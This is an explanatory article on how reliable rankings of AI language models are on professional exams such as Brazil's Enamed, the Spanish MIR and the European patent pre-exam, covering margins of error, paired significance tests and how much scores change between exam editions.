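# How AI model scores and rankings on professional exams change from one edition to the next

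## What an exam score table says about AI models

Researchers often test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on exams written for people. They give several models the same medical, bar or patent attorney paper, count the correct answers and rank the models by score. The ranking usually rests on a single edition of the exam, meaning the paper from one year or session. The next edition has different questions, so the scores would probably differ somewhat, and two models with close scores might change places. The larger these changes are, the less reliable a ranking from one edition is.

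### The exam

A licensing exam has to test the same competence every year with questions that candidates have not seen. Exam boards do this with a blueprint, which sets the subjects and skills a paper covers and often the number of questions on each subject. Brazil's national exam for final-year medical students, the Enamed, is a typical case. Inep (2025), the federal education institute that runs it, set the rules in June 2025. There is one paper a year, with 100 multiple-choice questions, each with four options and one right answer. Internal medicine, surgery, gynaecology and obstetrics, paediatrics, and family and community medicine get equal numbers of questions, while mental health and public health are covered across all five. The questions come from a national item bank and follow a blueprint called the "reference matrix", which a July order, Inep's *Portaria Nº 478, de 18 de julho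 de 2025* (2025), put into effect.

Each edition is therefore one of a great many sets of 100 questions that the same blueprint would have allowed.

Researchers who test AI models generally report the raw score, which is the number or percentage of questions answered correctly, before any scaling. The pass mark is often set on a different scale. Inep's *Perguntas Frequentes*, a government question-and-answer sheet, puts it at 60 points in every edition of the Enamed, but the number of correct answers needed to reach 60 points varies with the exam's difficulty.

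Even the answer key can change after the exam. Inep's *Edital Nº 81, de 25 de junho de 2025* (2025), the official notice of the first edition, scheduled the exam for 19 October 2025, the preliminary key for 22 October and the results of appeals for 5 December. Between the preliminary key and the appeal results, Inep can annul a question or correct its official answer. It did both in 2025, so a model's score against the preliminary key may differ from its score against the final one.

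### How a model takes it

Before testing a model, researchers have to settle what evaluators call the protocol. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), includes four decisions in the protocol: which questions to include, how to format the prompt, how to query the model and how to score the output.

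In *Performance of Large Language Models on the Brazilian National Medical Education Examination* (2026), da Silva, Roeder and colleagues gave ten AI systems all 100 questions from an Enamed exam, copied into plain text. Every system got the same Portuguese instructions, which asked for one final option and a short justification, and none could browse the web or use other tools. Software then compared the chosen options with the preliminary answer key.

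Nine of the systems were general commercial models. The tenth was Charcot, a Voa Health product specialised in Brazilian Portuguese and medicine. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero. That reduces the variation in a model's answers but doesn't remove it, so they tested every system in five runs of the full exam, shuffling the questions and the options each time.

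The study calls its exam "ENAMED 2026", but it almost certainly used the October 2025 edition. The study appeared in May 2026, and candidates did not sit the 2026 exam until 13 September, as Almeida (2026) reported in *Enamed 2026*. An exam-preparation firm's copy of the October exam, Medway's *ENARE 2026 Objetiva tipo 1* (2025), carries the same "2026" label, and its question 77, on care for riverside and Indigenous communities, matches the question 77 that the researchers describe. The copy has four options per question, in line with Inep's rule, but the study reports five. Blind guessing would therefore score about 25%, not the 20% that the study gives.

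| System | Mean correct answers per run, out of 99 | Mean raw score | Published 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charcot | 96.0 | 96.97% | 96.36–97.58% |
| GPT-5 | 93.4 | 94.34% | 92.93–95.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.0 | 93.94% | 93.33–94.55% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 91.0 | 91.92% | 91.92–91.92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4 | 91.31% | 90.91–91.72% |
| GPT-4o | 90.0 | 90.91% | 90.91–90.91% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.0 | 89.90% | 89.29–90.51% |
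| Grok 4 | 87.2 | 88.08% | 87.88–88.48% |
| DeepSeek v3.2-exp | 84.8 | 85.66% | 84.65–86.46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.0 | 73.74% | 72.93–74.55% |

The total is 99 because Inep annulled one question. Every system lost a mark on question 77 because all ten chose option B in all five runs, while the preliminary key had D. Inep later changed the key to B. With the corrected key, every score in the table rises by one question, about one percentage point, and the order doesn't change.

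Most of these systems are close together. Fewer than nine questions separate Charcot in first place from Grok 4 in eighth, and Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o lie within a single question of one another. Only GPT-4o-mini is far behind. (In a side study of seven smaller or openly downloadable models, the scores ran from 47% to 82%, a much wider spread.)

The narrow intervals in the last column reflect only the differences between runs. For Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o they have zero width, because each model got the same total in all five runs. The intervals don't measure how much a score would change with 99 other questions.

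The researchers also ran two kinds of significance test, which gave different results. A rank-based test on the run totals, corrected for the number of comparisons, found significant differences between 8 of the 45 pairs of systems. Charcot ranked significantly higher than Grok 4, DeepSeek v3.2-exp and GPT-4o-mini, but its differences from the other six were not significant. A regression on the individual answers, which allowed for the difficulty of each question, found a significant difference between Charcot and every other system except GPT-5.

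Neither test is conclusive. The rank test used only five totals per system and did not distinguish Charcot from GPT-4.1, even though Charcot's worst run (95 correct) beat GPT-4.1's best (90). The regression, by contrast, counted too much evidence. After adjusting for question difficulty, it treated a system's five answers to the same question as independent, but five nearly identical answers provide much less information than answers to five different questions. Da Silva and colleagues list the use of a single exam from a single year among the study's limits, and warn that the results may not carry over to future editions.

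### How many editions such studies use

Studies commonly test models on only one edition of an exam. In *Performance of large language models in the Chinese National Medical Licensing Examinations*, Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies of language models on Chinese medical exams, most of them on the national licensing exam, which has 600 questions. The studies report 51 scores for nine models. Two early models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, account for 40 of these scores, so the review is a better guide to how researchers design these studies than to what current models can do.

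The stated exam years range from 2017 to 2024. Six studies used the 2022 edition, three used 2020, and three used 2021, while the 2023 and 2024 editions were each used in one study. Four studies did not state the year.

Only three of the 14 studies used more than one edition of an exam. Two of them tested only GPT-3.5, one on the 2017 to 2021 exams and the other on the 2020 to 2022 exams, so they can show how one model's score changes but not whether a ranking holds. The third, by Luo and colleagues, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the 2020 and 2021 exams, and the models ranked in the same order both times. But more than nine percentage points separated each model from the next, so the order was far less likely to change than in the Brazilian table, where second and third place are less than half a point apart.

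The figures that Zong and colleagues collected suggest that lining up scores from different studies by year would not make up for the shortage. On the full 2022 paper, one team reported that GPT-3.5 answered 219 of 600 questions correctly (36.5%), while another team reported 324 (54%). The prompt, the model version or the means of access may have differed. Nobody can tell which, because the team with the lower figure didn't report when it ran the test or how it accessed the model. If differences like these can plausibly shift a score by 17.5 points, then comparing one team's 2021 result with another team's 2022 result reveals very little about the two exam papers. A usable comparison needs to test the same models under the same protocol on each edition.

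### Three meanings of "A ranks above B"

Suppose a table puts model A above model B. The narrowest reading is that A does better on these questions. Write $p_{A,i}$ for the chance that A answers question $i$ correctly. On a paper of $n$ questions, A's expected score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{A,i}$$

If a model always gives the same answers, every $p_{A,i}$ is either 0 or 1, the raw score equals this average exactly, and we can compare A with B by counting correct answers, without statistics. If the answers vary, one run only estimates the average, and more runs on the same questions make the estimate more precise. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call this average benchmark accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards institute NIST.

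People usually mean something broader, that A is better than B on this exam in general. That claim covers all the questions the exam board could have set under its blueprint, and the printed exam is a sample of them. Keller and colleagues use the term generalized accuracy for performance over such a wider universe of similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of their work, compares generalized accuracy with accuracy on the fixed set of questions in GPQA-Diamond, which are difficult science questions. The confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also allow for the choice of questions, and some pairs of models differ significantly on the fixed set but not over the wider universe.

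A hospital or a student choosing a model may instead want to predict whether model A will beat model B on next year's exam. That exam will be another selection of questions, so chance will affect its result too. If A would get 93% of all possible questions right and B 92%, B will still quite often score higher on a 99-question exam, even though A is the better model. The exam may also change, for instance when the board revises the blueprint or when treatment guidelines change.

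In each of the five Brazilian runs, Claude Opus 4.1 answered 91 of the 99 questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 90. Claude Opus 4.1 was one question ahead on those questions, with that prompt and answer key, and no test could change that. But a one-question lead is almost no evidence that it would do better on the Enamed in general or on the next exam paper.

### The argument behind a ranking

Few readers of a table stop at the count. The step from the table to a general verdict is an argument, usually an unspoken one, with four premises:

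1. The models would score the same if run again.
2. The gap between A and B is larger than the choice of questions could produce.
3. Other editions give the same order.
4. No model had seen the paper.

Conclusion: A is better than B at this exam.

The argument assumes that a model gets the same score every time it is run, which is not strictly true of most systems in the Brazilian table. GPT-5 got between 91 and 95 questions right depending on the run, while its average lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.4 of a question. A researcher who ran each model once could easily have ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first. The argument still holds if scores vary between runs by clearly less than the gap between the models, which is true of Charcot's lead over GPT-4.1 but not of GPT-5's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

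The published intervals do not test the assumption about the choice of questions. The Enamed had been held only once when the study came out, so there were no other editions to compare. Outsiders cannot check whether the exam questions were in Charcot's training data, because Voa Health does not disclose that data.

That last gap is a problem because contamination, the presence of exam questions or answers in a model's training data, can make the other evidence look better than it is. A model that has memorised an exam will tend to get similar scores from run to run, and may lead by a margin too wide for the choice of questions to explain. Only testing it on an exam it had not seen would show that its advantage was false.

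The sections that follow test each of the four premises against published data, beginning with the choice of questions.

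## The margin of error on a single paper

An exam paper is a sample of the questions its blueprint allows, so a model's score on it is an estimate with a margin of error. That margin depends mostly on the number of questions. On a paper the length of the Enamed, it is larger than every gap between adjacent models in the Brazilian table except the one between GPT-4o-mini and the model above it.

### The standard error of one score

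Suppose a model would answer a share $p$ of all possible questions correctly, and the exam board draws $n$ of them at random. Each question then adds one correct answer with probability $p$ and none with probability $1-p$. The variance of one such draw is $p(1-p)$, and the average of $n$ independent draws has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. Its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the score expected over many comparable sets of questions:

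$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The questions don't have to be equally hard, because the chance of a correct answer on a randomly drawn question is still $p$. Researchers don't know $p$, so they use the measured score in its place. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score then covers the true value in about 95% of cases.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out how to apply this formula to language models and recommends printing the standard error next to every score. For a model that scores 85%, the margins are as follows. (The last column comes from a second formula, the Wilson interval, which works better on short papers.)

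| Questions | Correct answers | Margin from the simple formula | Simple 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 34 | ±11.1 points | 73.9–96.1% | 70.9–92.9% |
| 80 | 68 | ±7.8 | 77.2–92.8% | 75.6–91.2% |
| 200 | 170 | ±4.9 | 80.1–89.9% | 79.4–89.3% |
| 600 | 510 | ±2.9 | 82.1–87.9% | 81.9–87.6% |

The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. Even on the Chinese licensing exam, which has 600 questions, the range is almost six points wide. Scores on single subjects are much less precise than scores on whole papers. Each of the five main subjects in the Enamed has 20 questions, so a score of 85% in one of them has a margin of about ±16 points.

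For Claude Opus 4.1, whose published interval in the Brazilian table has zero width, the Wilson interval runs from 84.9% to 95.8%.

### Where the simple formula misleads

The formula is unreliable near the top of the scale. If a model answers all 40 questions on a paper correctly, the measured $p$ is 1 and the standard error is zero, even though the model could still miss other questions. With only one or two errors, the interval extends above 100%.

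In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how often such intervals fail. The 1.96 rule relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which is only reliable for large samples. They simulated 80,000 small tests of models whose true accuracy they had set, then counted how often the intervals contained the true value. On tests of 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, both of which did well even on very short tests.

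The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured score, where the standard error comes from that true accuracy and not from the measured score. Solving for the two ends gives the formula, which *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) uses in an equivalent form for language-model results:

$$\frac{2n\hat p + z^2 \pm z\sqrt{z^2 + 4n\hat p(1-\hat p)}}{2(n+z^2)}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

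Here $\hat p$ is the measured score. For a perfect 40 out of 40, the interval runs from 91% to 100%. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) uses the same interval for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which answered 171 of 172 rheumatology questions from Spanish exams correctly. The interval runs from 96.8% to 99.9%, while the simple formula would have given 98.3% to 100.6%.

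A popular alternative is the bootstrap, in which a computer redraws questions from the test thousands of times and records how much the score moves. It does badly on short tests. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) compared the available methods in simulations of tests with 15 to 100 questions and found that bootstrap intervals were almost always too narrow. For a single score on questions marked right or wrong, Arawjo also recommends the Wilson interval.

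Questions that share a case cause a different problem. Some exams ask several questions about one patient or one passage of text, and a model that misreads the case may get all of them wrong. Five such questions provide less information than five unrelated ones. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations from the average score within each case before squaring them:

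$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Big)^2}$$

In this formula, $s_{i,c}$ is the score (1 or 0) on question $i$ of case $c$, and $\bar s$ is the average score. If a model tends to get the questions of a case right or wrong together, the deviations within a case add up instead of cancelling out, and the error grows. When all cases have $m$ questions and the scores within a case have a correlation of $\rho$, the formula is equivalent to multiplying the ordinary standard error by $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. For 200 questions in 40 cases of five, with a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 1.34. The margin at a score of 85% then rises from ±4.9 to ±6.6 points, and the paper is only as informative as one with 111 unrelated questions.

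The correction can be much larger than that. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error for Anthropic's models was three times the simple one. On RACE-H, another reading test, with three or four questions per passage, it was only 10% larger. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) concludes that test designers should decide how many independent sources the questions come from, as well as how many questions to ask. Bowyer and colleagues found that the clustered formula also gives intervals that are too narrow on small tests.

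A model's repeated answers to the same question, like the five runs in the Brazilian study, also form a cluster. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, where models played the same games repeatedly, accounting for this clustering made the intervals for individual models about four times as wide (the median across four models).

A blueprint, by contrast, makes the true error smaller than the simple formula gives. The formula assumes that the board draws every question from one big pool, but a blueprint fixes the number of questions on each subject, so a paper can't, by bad luck, contain 40 questions on a model's weakest subject. The difference is usually slight. If a model scores 95%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 75% on five equally large subjects, setting exactly 20 questions on each narrows the margin on a 100-question paper from ±7.0 to ±6.9 points.

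The result is similar with real scores. García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested models on the January 2026 papers of four Spanish exams, for medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The best performer scored between 90.5% (nursing) and 99.5% (medicine). Treating the four professions as fixed parts of a single exam reduces the standard error of its overall score by about 1%. A very detailed blueprint would reduce it further, but clustering can easily increase it by more.

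### Eight editions of the Spanish residency exam

The medical paper among those four is the MIR, which ranks Spain's medical graduates for specialty training posts. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, gave four downloadable models every scored question from eight editions of it, from 2018 to 2025, for a total of 1,552. (They name each edition after the year of its official call, so their 2025 paper is the one that candidates sat in January 2026.)

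The models were Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-27B and MedGemma-27B, a version of Gemma with extra medical training. A Spanish prompt introduced the model as a candidate and asked only for the number of the correct option. The researchers took whichever option the model gave the highest probability as its answer. This procedure returns the same answer every time, so the intervals reflect only the choice of questions.

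The MIR gives three points for a correct answer, takes one away for a wrong one and gives none for a blank. Published results divide the total by three, which gives the net score:

$$\text{net} = c - \frac{w}{3}$$

where $c$ is the number of correct answers and $w$ the number of wrong ones. With every question answered, Gemma-3-27B had an average net score of 131.3 per edition and Qwen3-14B had 131.0. MedGemma-27B followed with 125.5 and Qwen3-8B with 95.8. On any single edition, the 95% interval was roughly ±16 net points.

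That figure follows from the standard error. A model that leaves no blanks has $w = n - c$, so its net score is $(4c-n)/3$, and each extra correct answer is worth four thirds of a point: one for the answer itself and a third for the penalty it avoids. The number of correct answers has a standard error of $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. The editions had 194 scored questions on average, and the two leading models got about 75.7% of them right, so

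$$1.96 \times \frac{4}{3} \times \sqrt{194 \times 0.757 \times 0.243} \approx 15.6$$

Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues got their ±16 by bootstrapping, which is safe enough with this many questions and scores this far from 100%.

The two leaders are 0.3 net points apart, or about two questions out of 1,552. That gap is about a fiftieth of the margin of error on one edition. The average over all eight editions still has a margin of about ±5.5 points, because having eight times as many questions divides the margin by $\sqrt{8}$. The data provide no basis for ranking Gemma-3-27B above Qwen3-14B on this exam.

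MedGemma's position is less clear. It trails Gemma by 5.8 points, about the same as the margin of error on either average. We would need a margin of error for the gap itself to judge whether it is meaningful.

### The gap between two models

If two models had taken different papers, the variances of their scores would simply add up:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

But models in a ranking usually answer the same questions. A hard paper lowers the scores of both models being compared, so much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. A paired comparison makes use of this by comparing the models question by question.

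Suppose that models A and B answer the same 200 questions, with these results:

| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A correct** | 160 | 12 |
| **A wrong** | 8 | 20 |

A has 172 correct answers (86%) and B has 168 (84%). On 180 questions the models are both right or both wrong, and these say nothing about which is better. The other 20 are the discordant questions, of which A won 12 and B won 8. If $b$ and $c$ now stand for these two counts, the gap is $(b-c)/n$, here 2 points, and its standard error is

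$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]}$$

For the example, this gives a standard error of 2.2 points and a 95% interval of 2 ± 4.4 points for A's lead over B. The unpaired formula would have given ±7.0. Pairing narrows the interval considerably, but it still runs from a 2.4-point lead for B to a 6.4-point lead for A.

The usual significance test for such data is McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to check whether a compressed language model has become less accurate than the original. If two models are equally good, each discordant question is as likely to go to one as to the other, so the test calculates how often 20 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 8, in either direction. This happens about half the time ($p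 \approx 0.5$). A variant called mid-p, which Arawjo recommends for short tests, gives 0.38. With 20 discordant questions, A would have to win at least 15 for the result to be significant at the 5% level, which means a lead of at least ten questions, or 5 points.

Comparing MedGemma with Gemma shows how much the number of questions matters. Across the eight MIR editions, MedGemma was 2.3 percentage points less accurate than Gemma, with an interval from 0.4 to 4.3 points and a McNemar $p$ of 0.027. That is moderately good evidence that the medical training made the model worse at this exam. On the 2025 paper alone, MedGemma was one point ahead with $p = 0.84$, which corresponds to about 13 questions that only MedGemma answered correctly and 11 that only Gemma did. A researcher with only that paper would have ranked the two models the other way round, but without statistical support.

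Published tables rarely include the number of discordant questions, so readers usually can't run McNemar's exact test. They can still rule out significance at the 5% level for any lead of fewer than six questions, however long the paper is. If one model answers all the discordant questions correctly, five of them give $p = 0.06$ and six give $p = 0.03$.

Under this rule, the average scores in the Brazilian table don't differ significantly among the systems in second to seventh place, from GPT-5 to GPT-4.1. Charcot's lead over each of the next four systems is also too small to be significant. Its lead over GPT-4o is exactly six questions, which would be significant only if GPT-4o got nothing right that Charcot got wrong.

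### How many questions a small gap needs

A result that isn't significant may mean that the models are equally good, or that the paper was too short. Before running a test, researchers can work out how large a gap it would probably detect. The usual target is 80% power, meaning that if the gap is real, the test has an 80% chance of finding it significant. Miller gives a general sample-size formula. When each model answers every question once, it comes to roughly

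$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times d}{\delta^2}$$

where $d$ is the share of discordant questions and $\delta$ is the true gap. With 10% discordant questions and a true gap of 2 points, the answer is about 1,950 questions, or ten papers of 200. On just one such paper, the chance of a significant result is about 15%.

Turned round, the formula gives the smallest gap that a paper can detect with 80% power:

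| Questions | 5% discordant | 10% discordant | 20% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 8.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 200 | 4.4 points | 6.3 points | 8.9 points |
| 600 | 2.6 points | 3.6 points | 5.1 points |
| 1,950 | 1.4 points | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |

The first cell is empty because 5% of 100 questions is only five, too few for any result to be significant. The values near it are rough because the formula is an approximation that works best with many discordant questions. Gaps smaller than those in the table can also be significant, but less often.

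A smaller gap in scores is enough to tell two models apart when they rarely disagree on individual questions. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, describes one change that raised a system's score by 3.0 points and another that raised a score by 3.5, with the same number of questions in each test. The 3.0-point gain was better evidence of improvement because the two versions compared disagreed on far fewer questions.

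*PolyRoute* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with 322 test questions, is one of the few leaderboards to publish such a calculation for its own entries. On average, any two of its top five fine-tuned systems disagree on 3.6% of the questions. At the stricter 1% significance level, the smallest detectable gap among them is 3.6 points, and the largest actual gap is 2.8. To reach 3.6 points, one system would have to be right on practically every question where the two disagree. The benchmark also reports results for individual languages, with about 26 questions each, but does not rank systems on them because the smallest detectable gaps would be far too large.

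A model that leads by one or two points on a 200-question professional exam may well be the better one, but the exam has too few questions to show it.

### Near the ceiling

High-scoring models are harder to tell apart, even though the margin of error is much smaller at 99% than at 85% because $p(1-p)$ is smaller. The gaps between the models' scores shrink too. Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong can separate them, and high scores leave fewer of these discordant questions. There can't be more of them than the two models' combined errors, so if the models make fewer than six errors between them, no significance test of this kind can tell them apart.

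*Frontier Large Language Models on the 2026 Spanish MIR Examination* (Carpio Salmerón, Carazo-Casas and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from the January 2026 paper. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort answered 199 of 200 questions correctly. Google's Gemini 3 Flash got 198 with a prompt that cast it as an experienced MIR specialist, and GPT-5.2 got 197 with that same prompt. GPT-5.2 therefore ranks first or third depending on a two-sentence instruction. The top two results contain three errors between them, so they can differ in correctness on at most three questions. The researchers ran no significance tests and warn against reading too much into small score differences.

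The study by García-Hidalgo and colleagues is broader, with 839 valid questions from the four professions. They tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude models from Anthropic (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5), running each once with a neutral prompt and once with an expert prompt, for 12 configurations in all. GPT-5.2 at high effort with the neutral prompt did best, with 795 correct answers, or 94.8% (interval 93.0–96.1%).

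The researchers had answers from all 12 configurations, as well as results from human candidates, for 828 of the questions. All the configurations answered the same 668 correctly and missed the same 10, so only the other 150 questions separated them.

Those 150 questions were enough to separate the weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which finished 80 questions behind the leader with the neutral prompt. But all six GPT-5.2 configurations and Claude Opus 4.5 with the neutral prompt finished within 11 questions of one another. Even an 11-question lead would be statistically significant under McNemar's test only if there were about 25 or fewer questions that one configuration got right and the other got wrong.

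The highest possible score was probably also below 100%. The researchers sent the models only the text of 34 nursing and pharmacy questions that came with an image, and some of those may have been unanswerable without the image.

Harder questions are better for distinguishing between models than more questions of the same kind. In the rheumatology study, GPT-6 Sol got 171 of 172 exam questions right and GPT-6 Luna got 168. Luna missed the one question that Sol missed and three others. That difference was not significant (exact McNemar $p = 0.25$, or 0.5 after the researchers' correction for the number of comparisons). Madrid-García and colleagues then gave the models a harder task, in which each question described a patient and listed possible diagnoses. On the 52 cases where the list included the right diagnosis, Sol was correct in 40 and Luna in 33, a significant difference ($p = 0.045$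 after correction).

### Is a fixed exam the whole population?

All these intervals treat the paper as a sample from something larger. One can object that the exam board published one particular paper and the models answered all of it, so their scores, like a census, have no sampling error.

*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) makes this argument in technical form. Anyone who repeated the evaluation would use the same questions, so differences in difficulty between them are not sampling noise. This reasoning is correct for some purposes, such as finding out which of two models did better on a given published test. Keller and colleagues agree that the ordinary interval is too wide for this purpose.

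However, the objection applies only to the score on this one paper. Hardly anyone consults a ranking to learn which model would come first if the same paper were set again. For any claim about the exam in general, the choice of questions is a source of error, and the interval has to include it.

A middle position is to treat the board's item bank as the population. If the bank holds $N$ questions and the paper uses $n$ of them, the standard error is multiplied by about $\sqrt{1-n/N}$. This factor is zero when the paper uses the entire bank, so the objection then holds completely. When the paper uses 100 of 1,000 questions, the margin is only 5% narrower. But the correction matters for small pools. In tests on real evaluation results, *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* found that predictions of how much scores would vary were off by 13–35% without it.

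A more serious difficulty is that no board draws its questions at random. Committees write, select and balance them, and Miller describes the wider pool as hypothetical. The standard error is therefore valid only if a paper behaves roughly like a random draw. Recurring exams make it possible to check whether it does. If so, a model with a true accuracy of 85% should get scores within about 7 points of each other on 95% of pairs of 200-question editions. If larger gaps are more common than that, the editions themselves must differ, and the margin of error from a single paper is too small.

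## How much scores change between editions

On most exams with published scores for several editions, a model's scores vary somewhat more between editions than expected from the choice of questions alone. Most of the extra variation seems to come from all models' scores rising or falling together.

### The parts of a score

Write $X_{me}$ for the raw score of model $m$ on edition $e$. It has five parts:

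$$X_{me} = \mu + a_m + b_e + c_{me} + \varepsilon_{me}$$

- $\mu$ is the overall mean, the average score of all the models on all the editions.
- $a_m$ is the model effect, the distance between model $m$'s long-run average and the overall mean. This is what a ranking tries to measure.
- $b_e$ is the edition effect, the amount by which an edition raises or lowers the scores of all models together. An exam committee that writes harder questions one year produces a negative edition effect.
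- $c_{me}$ is the model-by-edition interaction, which comes from an edition suiting one model better than the others. A law paper full of deadline calculations would cost a model that is bad at dates more than its rivals.
- $\varepsilon_{me}$ is the question sampling error, the luck of which questions were printed. Its typical size is the standard error of a single score.

When two models take the same paper, subtracting one score from the other removes both $\mu$ and $b_e$:

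$$X_{Ae} - X_{Be} = (a_A - a_B) + (c_{Ae} - c_{Be}) + (\varepsilon_{Ae} - \varepsilon_{Be})$$

If an exam edition lowers every model's score by five points, the ranking stays the same. Only sampling error and the interaction between model and edition, meaning that an edition is harder for some models than for others, can change the ranking.

Patent attorney exams provide a worked example. The European Qualifying Examination licenses people to represent clients before the European Patent Office. In the years studied it included a pre-examination of 20 problems, each with four statements to mark true or false. Khera, Alamian and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations*, gave ten of these papers as complete PDFs to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, with these results:

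| Year | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Average of the two | GPT-4o's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 80% | 67% | 73.5% | 13 |
| 2013 | 83% | 77% | 80.0% | 6 |
| 2014 | 65% | 61% | 63.0% | 4 |
| 2015 | 68% | 60% | 64.0% | 8 |
| 2016 | 68% | 79% | 73.5% | −11 |
| 2017 | 71% | 71% | 71.0% | 0 |
| 2018 | 70% | 61% | 65.5% | 9 |
| 2019 | 71% | 71% | 71.0% | 0 |
| 2021 | 61% | 68% | 64.5% | −7 |
| 2022 | 63% | 60% | 61.5% | 3 |
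| Mean | 70.0% | 67.5% | 68.75% | 2.5 |

In 2013 the two models averaged 80%, 11.25 points above their overall mean of 68.75%. GPT-4o scored 83% that year, which is the sum of the overall mean, its model effect (1.25), the estimated edition effect (11.25) and a remainder of 1.75. In 2016 the estimated edition effect was 4.75, but Opus scored 11 points higher than GPT-4o because the remainders were −6.75 for GPT-4o and +6.75 for Opus.

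The remainder combines the interaction between model and edition with sampling error. The estimated edition effect also partly reflects chance, because a paper that happens to include many hard questions lowers both scores. Total scores alone can't show whether the committee raised the difficulty or the paper was harder by chance.

### Generalizability theory

This way of splitting up scores comes from generalizability theory, a branch of test theory that the American psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and early 1970s. The theory treats a test score as an estimate of the average score over many equally suitable conditions, such as other questions, examiners or days. Each kind of condition is called a "facet". A first study varies the facets and estimates how much variance each one adds. A second calculation estimates how much the error would shrink with more questions,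 examiners or days.

For a model sitting an exam, the facets are the edition and the questions within it. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of the edition effects and $\sigma_c^2$ that of the interactions. If a model with accuracy $p$ takes $k$ editions of $n$ questions each, the error variance of its average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_c^2}{k} + \frac{p(1-p)}{kn}$$

More questions per paper shrink only the second term. To reduce the first, researchers have to add editions.

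How much of this error matters depends on how people use the score. The whole expression matters to someone who wants to know whether a model gets 80% of such questions right. If they only want to know whether model A is better than model B on the same exam papers, $\sigma_b^2$ drops out, along with the sampling error the two models share.

The expression can also be used to estimate how much the editions themselves add to the variance of a model's scores. With one score per edition ($k = 1$), the variance across editions should be about $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_c^2 + p(1-p)/n$, so subtracting the chance term, $p(1-p)/n$, from the observed variance gives the estimate. The subtraction has to use variances, not standard deviations (the typical distance from the average). If the observed standard deviation is 5 points and chance alone would produce 4, the editions add $\sqrt{5^2 - 4^2} = 3$ points,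 not 1.

For GPT-4o and Opus in the table above, the standard deviation across papers is about 7.0 points. Chance accounts for 5.2 points, which leaves 4.7 after subtracting the variances. GPT-4o's lead has a standard deviation of 7.3 points, the amount expected by chance if two models answered 80 statements independently. Models tend to miss the same questions, so the real chance figure is a little lower. A small interaction between model and paper is therefore possible, but the results from these ten papers can be explained without one.

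### Thirteen set-ups on twelve patent papers

The main part of the patent study used only the legal half of the pre-exam, which has ten problems and 40 statements. Khera and colleagues tested thirteen model set-ups on that half of all twelve pre-exams held from 2012 to 2024 (the 2020 exam was cancelled because of the pandemic). Two of the set-ups were the same small Llama model installed in different ways. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

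The average score across all thirteen set-ups peaked at 0.77 in 2013 and stayed between 0.58 and 0.69 in the other eleven years. How much of this variation could be due to chance depends on how similar the models' errors are. If the errors were unrelated, the choice of statements would give the average a standard deviation of about 2 points. If all the set-ups missed the same statements, the standard deviation would be 7.6 points. The spread across the other eleven years falls between these two figures. The 2013 average was 14 points above the median, nearly twice the larger figure, so that year's paper was probably easier for the models.

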